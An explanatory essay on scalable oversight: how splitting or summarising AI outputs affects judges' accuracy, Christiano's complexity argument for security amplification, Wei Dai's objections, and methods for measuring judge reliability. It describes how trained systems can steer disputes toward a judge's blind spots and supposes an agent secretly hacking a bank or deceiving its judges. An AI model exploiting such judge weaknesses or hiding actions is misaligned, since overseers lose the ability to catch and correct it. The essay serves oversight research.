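# Decomposing and Abstracting What Overseers Evaluate

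## Why judges fail on unfamiliar material, and what breaking it up is meant to do

Decomposition and abstraction are two ways of making an AI system's work easier to check. Decomposition means splitting the work into smaller parts and judging them separately. Abstraction means replacing the work with a shorter or more general description and judging that instead. Both belong to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisor could not judge well unaided. The supervisor, which can be a person or another AI model, is usually called the judge. Judges are reliable on some kinds of material and poor on others, and both methods are meant to turn material that a judge evaluates badly into material that the same judge evaluates well.

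### How a judge's errors become the system's errors

A chatbot or coding assistant begins as a language model trained to continue text. Developers then shape its behaviour using judgements of its answers. Commonly, the model produces two answers to the same request and a judge marks the better one. Developers train a separate program, the reward model, on many thousands of these choices to predict which answers the judge would prefer. They then repeatedly adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. The judge is often an AI model following written instructions, because people are slow and expensive. Judges also grade new models before release and look for bad behaviour once customers are using them.

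Software can check some work, such as whether a program passes its tests or a formal proof is valid. But a judge has to decide whether a summary is fair or an experiment supports its conclusion, and training relies only on that verdict. Random errors by the judge do limited harm because they largely cancel out over thousands of answers. Systematic errors don't cancel out, so if a judge regularly prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the model learns to sound confident.

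In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine the use of AI agents to do safety research. Much of that research consists of what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that when developers train agents for human approval on such tasks, the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

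Training a model against a judge can lower the share of errors the judge catches, even if the judge gets no worse at the job. Suppose a model makes 200 errors in every thousand answers. Half are slips in calculation, of which the judge catches 90%, and half are misreadings of evidence, of which the judge catches only 10%. If training removes exactly the errors the judge catches, 10 slips and 90 misreadings remain. The model now makes half as many errors, but the judge, who used to catch 100 out of 200, would now catch 18 out of 100. Real training can have worse results, because a misreading that makes an answer more impressive earns a reward and becomes more common.

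AI systems also make mistakes that people rarely make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and names the file scheming_test.py. The model being tested can tell from the name that it is a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer who learned by checking human work may not think to look for it.

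### Distribution shift, in machines and in people

That reviewer faces distribution shift, which means that the inputs a judge receives differ in kind from those on which it learned or proved its skill. The term comes from machine learning. A program that learned to read handwritten digits from American envelopes will do worse on French ones, where the 1 has a long upstroke and looks rather like an American 7, even though nothing in the program has broken. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that many safety failures are caused by distribution shift, that shift is inevitable in general settings, and that no reward function fixed in advance can be correct everywhere. A judge's reliable range is the kinds of material on which its verdicts are known to be mostly right. Outside that range the verdicts may still be right, but nobody has grounds for relying on them.

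Training carries material out of the range, and so does the growth in what AI systems can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests these systems, expresses this growth as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated it at around 110 minutes for o3, then a leading OpenAI model. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were still improving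 fast and becoming harder to measure.

The trend in METR's time horizons deserves more trust than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. The time the horizon takes to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

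Even so, a 16-hour task is two working days of an expert's time, and AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. At the 50% horizon, about half the attempts fail by definition, and somebody has to find out which ones. METR can do this automatically because it mostly chooses tasks with clear, checkable success criteria, but much work has none. Developers can't simply pass the difficult verdicts to another AI either. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in METR's latest round did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On another task that calls for judgement, designing evaluations, newer models have improved in a year from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it.

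Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI safety for many years, argued in 2018 that people might judge unfamiliar material badly even if they had enough time. Machine learning systems go wrong under distribution shift, and he saw no reason to suppose that human judgement and values are exempt, since people formed their moral instincts on a narrow set of situations. His example is a player who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, and whether it matters if the game is saved first but never meant to be resumed, or if identical copies are running elsewhere. Few people have instincts about this that they would defend, and refusing to shut anything down is not a safe default, because it could waste vast resources on a mistake.

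Dai had come to think that people behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, and badly all around it. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a blunter version, in which a human being is a badly designed AI that has merely passed some tests on "a very narrow distribution of inputs". If so, even a well-meaning AI that looks for arguments people accept could find some that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Deliberate manipulation is worse, because the manipulator has an easy target to optimise, namely whether the person agrees, while a defender must tell manipulation from useful information.

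The analogy is weak in one respect, because image classifiers can fail on pictures that differ only slightly from ordinary ones, while human reasoning has worked far from the conditions in which it evolved, as it does in quantum mechanics. Dai granted that slow reasoning and gut reaction check each other, but pointed out that both can err in the same direction, most obviously when a person wants a conclusion to be true. His argument gives no measure of how small the sensible region is. It seems most persuasive for moral and philosophical questions, where nothing outside the judge's own thinking will reveal a mistake, and least persuasive for code.

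### Oversight as a matter of cost

The post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* gives a different account of the problem, with code as its main example. It grants that a very powerful AI might take actions too subtle for anyone to understand, but its central case is more ordinary. An AI takes a great many actions, and people could eventually understand any one of them, but only by spending more time on it than they can spare. Suppose an AI agent submits code to fix a bug, and a reviewer must decide how good the fix is and whether it plants a security hole. The reviewer needs to understand parts of the existing code, the tests the agent added and what the change was supposed to do, but doesn't need to know the best possible fix. This is feasible for one submission but not for ten thousand.

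On this account, what matters is the budget of human labour per action, and better oversight means a better verdict for the same money or the same verdict for less. The post expects this budget to matter because the first AI systems to pose serious risks may not be much cleverer than people. A project that spent its entire budget examining one dangerous action by such a system would almost certainly catch it, but an ordinary review could easily miss it. This view leads to different practical suggestions: developers might train on far fewer verdicts and spend much more on each, and researchers might measure how the quality of oversight changes with the resources they put in.

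The disagreement is partly about which cases to worry about, and the post concedes that the distinction disappears for sufficiently subtle actions. Where the distinction matters, it can be tested by giving judges more time and better tools. If their accuracy climbs steadily, the obstacle was a lack of time and tools, but if they stay wrong, or grow more confident in the same wrong answer, it was something closer to what Dai described. On either account, a model trained on hurried reviews will learn what the reviewers miss.

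The two accounts also imply different requirements for decomposition. If the problem is that evaluation takes too much time or money, splitting helps whenever it lets many cheap judges work in parallel or reserves expensive judges for the few parts that need them. If Dai is right, saving time is not enough, and the pieces have to be different kinds of questions from the original, ones that people can judge sensibly.

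### Splitting, summarising and factored cognition

Checking a restaurant bill is an everyday example of decomposition. The diner compares each line with what arrived at the table and then adds up the lines, so they don't have to judge whether the total "looks about right". A house buyer relies on abstraction when they read a surveyor's two-page report instead of climbing into the roof. The report is far easier to judge than the house, but its value depends entirely on whether the surveyor included problems such as rot.

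Factored cognition is more ambitious. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, defines it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. For example, a family choosing among thirty care homes could have thirty relatives each read one inspection report and answer the same three questions. A cousin who has read none of the reports would then rank the homes from the answers. No one holds the whole problem in mind. Ought calls the program that specifies how to divide the work a recipe. Factored cognition is attractive for oversight because a supervisor can inspect each step of the reasoning, instead of having only a final result to approve or reject.

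METR's definition of a long task shows where breaking work up will be hard. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could hand them out to a thousand people. A long task must be one that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces, such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. So as time horizons rise, AI systems can do more of the work that is hard to split. It may still be possible to split up the judging of that work, however. Strangers who write one line each will not discover a proof, but they may well be able to check one line each of a finished one.

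### Four conditions

Splitting or summarising an output gives a trustworthy verdict on the whole only if four things are true:

1. The judge is reliable on the pieces.
2. The pieces keep the information that decides the question.
3. Mostly correct verdicts on the pieces combine into a correct verdict on the whole.
4. All this still holds when training, or an adversary, has optimised the material to pass.

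Suppose an AI agent has rewritten a company's login system across forty files, and forty judges receive one file each. Condition 1 can fail immediately, because a smaller piece is not necessarily more familiar. A judge who could not follow the cryptography in the whole system may not be able to follow ten lines of it either. Paul Christiano, who helped found this line of work, built his approach on the hope that repeated splitting ends in questions people can handle. This is a working hypothesis that nobody has proved.

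Condition 2 fails if one file no longer checks whether a user's session has expired, on the assumption that another file does, and the other file doesn't. A context-limited judge, who sees only one piece of the work, would miss this fault because each file looks fine on its own. In whole-output judging, one judge sees all forty files at once, so the fault is at least visible. A summary can hide the fault just as easily, by truthfully describing the new system as one that "handles sessions".

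Someone then needs a rule for combining the forty verdicts into one. Rejecting the whole rewrite whenever any judge objects will throw out good work over one mistaken objection, but ignoring a single objection may let through the one real flaw. If the judges share a blind spot, their errors are also correlated, and forty approvals are little more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues consider decomposition as one remedy for hard-to-supervise tasks, but they warn that existing methods may not work because none has a good way to combine correlated evidence, which they regard as a central unsolved problem. They stress that an overall assessment can be badly wrong even when no single piece of evidence is.

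*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, states condition 4 precisely for debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. The post treats the human judge as a function H that takes a question x and returns an answer, with some randomness. A natural assumption is that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. This distribution could be the mix of questions that people normally receive, or it could be the induced distribution, the mix that reaches the judge once the AI systems have learned to play well. A small ε on the normal mix does not ensure safety on the induced one.

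If a judge is always wrong on one unusual type of question, which makes up 1% of ordinary questions, and right on all the others, the judge's error rate on ordinary questions is 1%. But if a system learns to steer every dispute towards that type, the judge's error rate on those disputes will be 100%. More generally, if training makes some questions up to r times as common as they were, the judge's error rate can rise from ε to as much as rε.

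According to the post, developers at least know the induced distribution, because they can observe how the trained systems behave. Finding the error rate ε on it is harder, because for many of these questions nobody has a correct answer to compare with the judge's. Someone replying under the post suggests that in some cases larger teams with more expertise and time could supply better answers, which would give a rough idea of ε. This will work for questions where more effort does bring people closer to the truth, as assumed in the cost account.

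## The argument that splitting a hard question leads to ordinary ones

Christiano hopes that repeated splitting ends in questions people can handle, and he has an argument for why it might. He developed the argument for a problem he calls security amplification, which is how to combine many judges into a group that is harder to mislead than any one of them. He assumes that the judges normally cooperate, meaning they answer honestly, volunteer useful information and follow instructions. An attack is any series of messages that makes a judge stop cooperating, such as a threat or a clever argument for sabotaging the project.

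Extra judges give no protection against an attack. Christiano pictures the group as many copies of himself. If each copy turns destructive at random on one day in a million, two copies will almost never do so on the same day, and the rest can overrule the bad one. But if an argument corrupts one copy, it will corrupt every copy that reads it. He proposes arranging the work so that no copy reads the whole argument.

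### The outline

Suppose every question has a measurable complexity, k. A group of judges splits a question into less complex ones and keeps splitting those until it reaches questions too simple to split, at complexity k₀. If the simplest attack on a single judge is more complex than k₀, the group can break up anything as complex as an attack before a judge has to read it. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on a single judge. Building a group out of such groups raises this minimum complexity again, and Christiano hopes that repeating the process will eventually leave no feasible attack.

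He lists what this outline still needs:

- a procedure for splitting questions
- a definition of complexity
- an argument that every question above k₀ splits into strictly simpler ones
- an argument that every question below k₀ is safe
- an argument that a group of cooperative judges is itself cooperative

Christiano's candidate for the procedure, meta-execution, relies on pointers, which are labels that stand for data. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates the need for them with a list of a million items, which is far too long to show to the first judge. A judge who instead receives "the list with first item [A] and remaining items [B]" can ask someone else to sort [B] and a third person to insert [A], without looking at either. Christiano also imagines a judge who goes wrong on reading the words "not playing solitaire". With pointers, judges can parse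 a sentence containing that phrase one word at a time and pass on a representation of its meaning, so that nobody reads the whole phrase. He later added a note that the general approach still seemed plausible to him, but that meta-execution could not work on its own.

### Complexity as rarity

To define complexity, Christiano imagines that someone asks him to pick a question at random. He might type random characters, or ask about an event in his own life, or divide all possible questions into a hierarchy and toss coins to choose a branch. He may use any strategy that isn't actively malicious. µ(Q) is the probability that this harmless process produces the question Q, and the complexity of Q is

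k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up about once in a million tries has a complexity of 20 bits, and each additional bit halves the probability. Complexity here means how rare a question is, not how hard it is to answer, so "Does God exist?" is a very simple question.

The argument depends on one strategy in particular. Half the time (a figure Christiano chose for concreteness), the process picks a question in the usual way, imagines someone splitting it, and returns one of the subquestions at random. Take the subquestion "When did wheat prices collapse?" It could come up while someone was working out whether the collapse helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu, or in many other inquiries. Call the subquestion Q′ and its possible parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose that each parent splits into N subquestions.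 The chance of arriving at Q′ through the parent Qᵢ is ½ (for using this strategy) times µ(Qᵢ) times 1/N. Adding up over all the parents gives

µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N

The left side is larger because the process can also produce Q′ in other ways.

Suppose each question splits into N = 16 subquestions, and the subquestion Q′ has 64 possible parents, each with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. The parents' probabilities add up to 2⁻³⁴, and dividing by 2N = 32 gives a lower bound of 2⁻³⁹ on the probability of Q′. Because the probability is strictly greater than this bound, Q′ is more than twice as probable as any of its parents, and complexity falls from 40 bits to less than 39. With 32 parents, the bound is 2⁻⁴⁰, the same as each parent's probability, so it guarantees no appreciable fall in complexity. With eight parents, the bound is 2⁻⁴², so Q′ could be almost two bits more complex than its parents.

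### What each piece has to leave out

If a parent Qᵢ accounts for a share pᵢ of the parents' total probability, the inequality can be rearranged as

k(Qᵢ) − k(Q′) > log(1/pᵢ) − log 2N

The term log(1/pᵢ) measures, in bits, how hard it is to guess the parent question from the subquestion. The term log 2N is the penalty for splitting a question N ways, which is 5 bits when N is 16. So the bound guarantees a simpler subquestion only if log(1/pᵢ) is at least 5 bits, meaning that a person who saw the subquestion would have at most a 1 in 32 chance of naming its parent. Splitting a question into 256 subquestions raises the requirement for each to 9 bits.

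The argument therefore depends on losing information. In the example of the rewritten login system, "Does this file check whether a session has expired?" is a simple question because it would come up in many code reviews. Adding "given that the payments file assumes it does" would help the judge see why the answer matters, but it would also make the question rarer and its parent question easier to guess. The group hasn't necessarily lost this information, since whoever asked the question still knows why they asked it. But that person has to know which files depend on which, and they too see only a small part of the system.

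Christiano thinks the real situation is better than the bound suggests. Some subquestions are simple enough to come up often without any parent, and a group receives varied questions, which increases the number of possible parents. But he says of the definition itself, "There's no way that this is the right definition". He suspects that a better account needs the network linking questions to subquestions to be a small-set expander, a network in which most links from any small cluster lead out of it. Without some such property, repeated splitting might keep returning to a few peculiar questions. He did not carry out that analysis.

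An attacker can draw from many questions, so Christiano also defines the complexity of a distribution η as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) for any question Q. If no question is more than r times as common under η as under the harmless process µ, the complexity is at most log r. The same factor r can raise a judge's error rate from ε to rε, whether the shift comes from an attacker or from AI systems trained to win debates. A judge who fails on one harmless question in 10⁸ would fail on at most about 1% of the questions from a distribution with 20 bits of complexity.

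### Which questions are safe

Christiano feels "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) contain no attack, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same for numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He isn't sure where between them attacks would begin to appear. He imagines the judge as a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist whom colleagues have briefed on every problem they can think of.

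Christiano also describes how to test the lower figure. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people would need fifty years to write 100 million. But one idea can yield many questions, and testers need to try only those that might be attacks. Christiano guesses that people who are even slightly selective would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling does. Red teams, which attack a system to expose its weaknesses, could mix such questions into the ordinary collection of training data. He would be surprised if they found an attack on a careful judge, and if they did, he would expect to be able to strengthen the judge against it.

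All this is intuition about an experiment that Christiano proposed, not a result. A test of 10⁸ random questions would miss an attack that has a 10⁻⁸ chance of appearing in each question about 37% of the time, so even a clean run would leave some doubt. More seriously, the test is meant to find questions that turn a judge against the project, not questions that the judge simply gets wrong. For example, people constantly ask whether a company is a good investment, and they often get the answer wrong. Even if every step of Christiano's argument held and hard questions could be split into common ones, developers would still have to find out whether their judges answered those correctly.

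If each round of splitting removed only one bit, going from 100 bits to 27 would take 73 rounds. With each question split into 16, the last round would contain about 10⁸⁸ questions. Christiano accepts that the full tree would take far too much work, and nobody would run it. In his wider scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, developers train a model to imitate a small group of judges, build the next group from copies of that model, and repeat.

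### How little such a judge would see

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders distinguishes two kinds of judge that readers of Christiano tend to confuse. A high-bandwidth judge has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth judge can receive only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Saunders takes Christiano's figures of 10⁸ and 10³⁰ as sizes for this set and converts them into material a person might see.

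| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | about 10 words | about 38 words |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Because the set of possible inputs is finite, developers could in principle record the judge's response to each one and replace the judge with a lookup table. Saunders points out that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task together should also doubt that low-bandwidth judges could do it.

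High-bandwidth judges bring common sense, and Saunders thought developers could already have built some version of the scheme with them. But they are less secure, because one corrupted copy can corrupt others, and the risk grows with the number of copies. He warns that people who find the high-bandwidth version plausible shouldn't become more confident in it because Christiano is confident, since Christiano's confidence mostly concerns the low-bandwidth version. However, if high-bandwidth judges can't do a task by splitting it, low-bandwidth judges can't either, which is a reason to care about Ought's experiments with people.

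### The translation objection

Wei Dai's main counterexample is translation. A bilingual person has absorbed thousands of pairs of sentences and can turn a new French sentence into English without knowing how. They can use this skill only by reading the sentence, so they can't divide the task among colleagues. The same goes for a judge who can hear that a translation is stilted but can't say which word is at fault.

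Christiano accepts the example but proposes to keep splitting anyway. No translator would see the entire sentence, and the translation would get worse. After enough rounds, the group might know no French and be able only to suggest consulting a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", a judge who can respond only to the billion or so most common questions.

Dai raised the point again in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), and in the discussion that followed Christiano sketched how such judges might translate after all. They would try dividing the sentence at each possible place, list plausible meanings for the two halves, and ask which combinations made sense. For a difficult phrase, they would ask whether it was an idiom, look up similar constructions in a database, and check whether a proposed meaning fitted them. Dai offered a subtly ambiguous sentence about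 undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano's method found one reading easily, but he wasn't sure it could find the other without a very large database search or a deliberate search through neighbouring meanings. He was optimistic because he had played a game in which one person names a task that seems impossible to split and the other splits it, and had found it "very hard to get stuck".

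Dai also objected that splitting can replace a task with one that is harder to learn. Machine learning systems had already learned to translate well from pairs of sentences, but no system had learned enough linguistics to rebuild the skill from rules. A program may also learn to predict one property of a molecule far more easily than it could learn to simulate the quantum mechanics behind it. Christiano agreed that, as a general restriction, learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the original task. He thought the group could often use whatever regularity an ordinary learning system would have found. Some of these regularities would be opaque rules that happen to work, and developers would need a separate argument that those rules were safe.

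Mistakes are also hard to correct. When a customer reports a bad translation, ordinary training adjusts the entire network a little. In a vast tree of small questions, somebody has to find the answer that caused the error. A person would normally do this by looking through intermediate results for one that sounded wrong, but low-bandwidth judges can't. Christiano responded by proposing to leave the tree alone, add the bad case to a store of experience, and have the judges consult it next time.

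Christiano was more hopeful about pictures. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes his account of three rounds of a game in which two players argue about what an image shows. One player claims that it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then that an ear's edges meet at about 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may inspect. Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily, and that splitting the question could therefore classify images. Three informal rounds are weak evidence, and pictures may also be a favourable case, because the pixels determine much of what a picture shows, whereas the meaning of a sentence depends on habits of usage outside it.

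### Knowing what people want

Dai worried more about the knowledge judges need to split a request at all. He uses "corrigibility" to mean, roughly, being helpful to the user while keeping the user in control. This requires a judge to understand the user, notice when a request is ambiguous, and balance what the user asked for against what the user values. People do much of this, as they do much of translation, without being able to explain how. Dai expects judges who see only fragments to take requests too literally without realising it. If a user asks the system to make some money, it might hack into a bank undetected because it never learned that the user would object.

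Christiano classes the bank robbery as a failure of competence that a reasonably capable system should avoid. If the system hid the robbery because it expected the user to correct it, that would be a failure of corrigibility, which he thinks is easier to rule out. He concedes that a small core of reasoning cannot reliably detect ambiguities, but he hopes that this ability will grow as the group does.

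Saunders argued that judges who see only a little during the work can still be thoroughly prepared for it. AI researchers could train the judges for as long as they liked, write a manual on how small questions go wrong, and test the judges with trick questions. Dai replied that judges who follow such a manual are "human transistors" carrying out an algorithm, so developers might as well program a computer. Christiano answered that the scheme could turn an algorithm that works but is hopelessly slow into one fast enough to compete. Dai pointed out that this wouldn't require people. Christiano argued for keeping them, saying that a person reading even a very small input can do much more than hand-written code.

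Overall, he thought Dai's post was a reasonable objection but not a decisive one. He awarded it $5,000 in a contest he had set up for criticisms of his approach.

### Whether limited judges can reach any conclusion

Losing French would matter less if the group could learn it again. Christiano therefore asks whether impoverished judges are universal, meaning that enough of them working together could reason arbitrarily well without getting stuck at some level. If they are, a lookup table of answers to a limited set of simple questions forms a core, and a group can build any reasoning by consulting it enough times. Some core must exist if people themselves are universal, because the answers to every question a person could put into words in a lifetime would form one. Nobody has shown that a small core exists. Christiano thought that, if his approach worked at all, there was about a 50% chance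 that it would use an explicit core that people understood, and that otherwise it would use a messy one learned from people.

The group could get missing knowledge from books, records and human experts. Dai thought this would bring back the original problem, because showing an outside expert large pieces of material may corrupt the expert, while showing only small pieces keeps the group from using the expert's unspoken knowledge. Christiano replied that the problem remains but no longer affects how developers train the system.

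He later tried to define universality precisely, by comparing a group of judges with a computer program that the group is examining. Write 𝔼¹ for the group's estimates, 𝔼² for the beliefs that someone could reasonably attribute to the program, and 𝔼 for the expectations of an outside observer. The group dominates the program if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates,

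𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

For example, if the observer learns that the group puts the chance of a security hole at 30% and that the program's beliefs imply 80%, the observer should settle on 30%. A method is universal if it produces a dominating group for every program. Such a group would be very useful for oversight, because an observer would have no reason to expect that a program's plan to deceive the judges would work.

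Unfortunately, the definition depends on the observer. A French speaker knows things that low-bandwidth judges have lost, so to that speaker the group isn't universal. Christiano suggests evaluating the group from an equally impoverished point of view, which he admits risks begging the question. When a reader objected, he compared the result to learning that an AI system would look safe to anyone who didn't know much chemistry. The system might still cause a chemical accident, but he thought one should be fairly happy with that result. The comparison is reasonable if the judges have lost a body of facts like chemistry, but it is much less reassuring if they have lost their sense of what people want, since overseers need that to recognise a bad outcome.

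### Sensible parts, harmful whole

Christiano considers it an open question whether a group of cooperative judges is itself cooperative. "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", he wrote to Dai, and a reader of his work on security amplification similarly complained that the approach amounted to building a bureaucracy and trusting it to behave. One danger is that ideas spread through a large group because they are good at spreading, and some could come to act like agents with their own aims. Christiano thinks making groups more secure and reliable would probably address this, but he says the tools to analyse it are missing.

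His other example uses only two harmless-looking questions. One judge answers "What does the user want?" by describing the user's values. Another receives the description and answers "What behavior is best according to those values?" The description is bound to be imperfect, so even if both judges answer reasonably, the behavior they arrive at may exploit its errors or prevent the user from correcting them.

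Christiano advises never asking the latter question, however good the description. The group should instead ask what to do given its best guess about the user's values, because a judge who knows that the values are a guess has a reason to check with the user. Similarly, it shouldn't ask for the fastest way to make toast without also asking for the drawbacks. He isn't sure that every search in a large tree can be done this carefully. He also says that the people running the scheme can't rely on good sense alone and would have to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, a theoretical problem he considers unsolved. In the example about values, the warning takes only a few extra words. But including a warning specific to one task makes the question rarer, and the complexity argument depends on leaving such details out.

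## Measuring where a judge is reliable and whether splitting helps

Christiano's argument leaves open which questions a judge answers correctly. Researchers can find out by testing the judge on items with known correct verdicts and counting its mistakes separately for each kind of item. An overall score can hide a kind on which the judge is not much better than chance. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), AI judges with basic instructions were right 96.6% of the time when deciding whether answers were accurate. But 359 of their 406 mistakes were on the test's ambiguous items, where they were right only 62% of the time.

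### Sorting the test items

Each item's length, subject, difficulty and novelty are worth recording. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide a usable method for length in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. They assembled 1,944 judging tasks on documents averaging over 9,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word), with experts' verdicts for comparison. Within each of six datasets, they sorted the items by length and divided them into four equal groups, because fixed cut-offs would have left some groups almost empty.

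Accuracy generally fell with length for scientific surveys, long chains of reasoning and one of two sets of research reports. It didn't fall for creative writing, and medical reviews showed no clear pattern. A developer who split everything above a certain length would therefore split some material whose length wasn't lowering accuracy. These long documents were hard to judge at any length, however. The best of 32 combinations of model and instructions averaged 67% accuracy, and the mean across all 32 was 56%.

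The context length at which accuracy starts to fall also depends on the judge. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the small judging model Kev-4B picked the better of two responses 78% of the time with about 4,000 tokens of context, roughly as well as much larger models. At 8,000 tokens, its accuracy fell by about 20 points, while GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% at every length tested, up to 64,000. Two other judges scored about 46% overall, mainly because they rejected long inputs, but scored 70% and 74% on the items they answered. A test should count such rejections separately, since splitting the input could prevent them even if it didn't make the judge any better at evaluating text.

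The measure of difficulty should not depend on the judge. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models attempt each problem 64 times and used the average success rate. When running that many attempts isn't feasible, the time an expert needs is a reasonable substitute.

Novelty is the hardest property to identify, but one workable sign is whether the subject is more recent than the judge's training data. Chen and colleagues describe a report that was supposed to explain Streamable HTTP, which Anthropic had recently released, but mostly discussed a different kind of streaming. The AI judge confused the two and gave the report 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. Old public test questions have the opposite problem, because the judge's training data may include them along with their answers.

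### Finding the right answers

A judge may reject a flawed proof because of a step that is fine, so checking its verdicts against those of experts is not enough. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides tests that detect this in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. For most of the flawed solutions, an expert has recorded where the error is or what it is. The judge gets one mark for calling the solution flawed and another for naming the same error as the expert. One set of programming items contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The second mark matters for splitting because a scheme can reject bad work by luck, after objecting to a piece that has nothing wrong with it.

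Planting errors in work that experts have approved takes less effort than finding errors that AI systems made themselves, and the researcher knows where each error is. However, planted errors may be easier to spot. A test of splitting should include both local errors, such as a wrong figure in one paragraph, and errors that lie between pieces, such as two plausible paragraphs that contradict each other. A test with only local errors would make splitting look more effective than it is.

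Sometimes the correct answers become known later. For example, a judge can assess last year's code changes, and the bug reports filed since then show which ones were faulty. An AI judge must not have seen those reports in training, and changes with undiscovered faults will wrongly count as good.

### Scoring each group

A judge can approve bad work or reject good work, and these mistakes should be counted separately because they have different causes. Zhou and colleagues found that AI judges rejected more correct answers as problems got harder. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. How often they caught wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty and depended much more on which model had written the answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the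 wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones carried an early mistake consistently through to the end.

These are 2025 results with models that are now old, but the consequence for measurement is general. Suppose a judge approves 95% of right answers and a fraction *f* of wrong ones. If a share *p* of a model's answers are right, the judge's approval rate is

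a = 0.95p + f(1 − p), so p = (a − f) / (0.95 − f)

Suppose the judge approves 90% of what it sees. If it catches 68% of wrong answers, *f* is 0.32 and about 92% of the answers are right, but if it catches only 17%, *f* is 0.83 and about 58% are right. A developer who measured the judge on a weak model's answers and then used it on a strong model's could misjudge the share of right answers by that much. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method that uses both rates to estimate a model's quality and lets them differ between kinds of output.

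Separate counts are also useful because a good average can hide missed errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models worked on very hard mathematics and then judged the steps of their own solutions. They judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This seems encouraging for judging in pieces, but it doesn't tell us what share of the bad steps the models caught. A judge that approved every step would be right about exactly the correct steps, so its score would equal the writing score. The comparison therefore shows only that the models did better than blanket approval.

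The judge should also state its confidence in each verdict. Researchers group verdicts by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right. If a judge is right on 39% of the verdicts it gave with 42% confidence, the gap is 3 points, and the average gap across groups is the calibration error. A judge can be perfectly calibrated without its confidence helping to locate mistakes, for example if it is right 77% of the time and always reports 77% confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 306 items about deception. GPT-5-mini was right on 77% of them, but its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance.

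### A fair comparison

To test a splitting scheme, researchers should use the same judges, the same items and the same total budget, and change only whether the judges see the whole output or pieces of it. If a whole-output judge gets 40 minutes for a report, eight context-limited judges should get five minutes each, minus their share of the time needed to split the report and combine the verdicts. With AI judges the budget is compute, and the whole-output judge should be allowed to use its share to read the report several times and take a vote among its verdicts. Researchers should also assign judges at random and decide in advance how to combine the verdicts.

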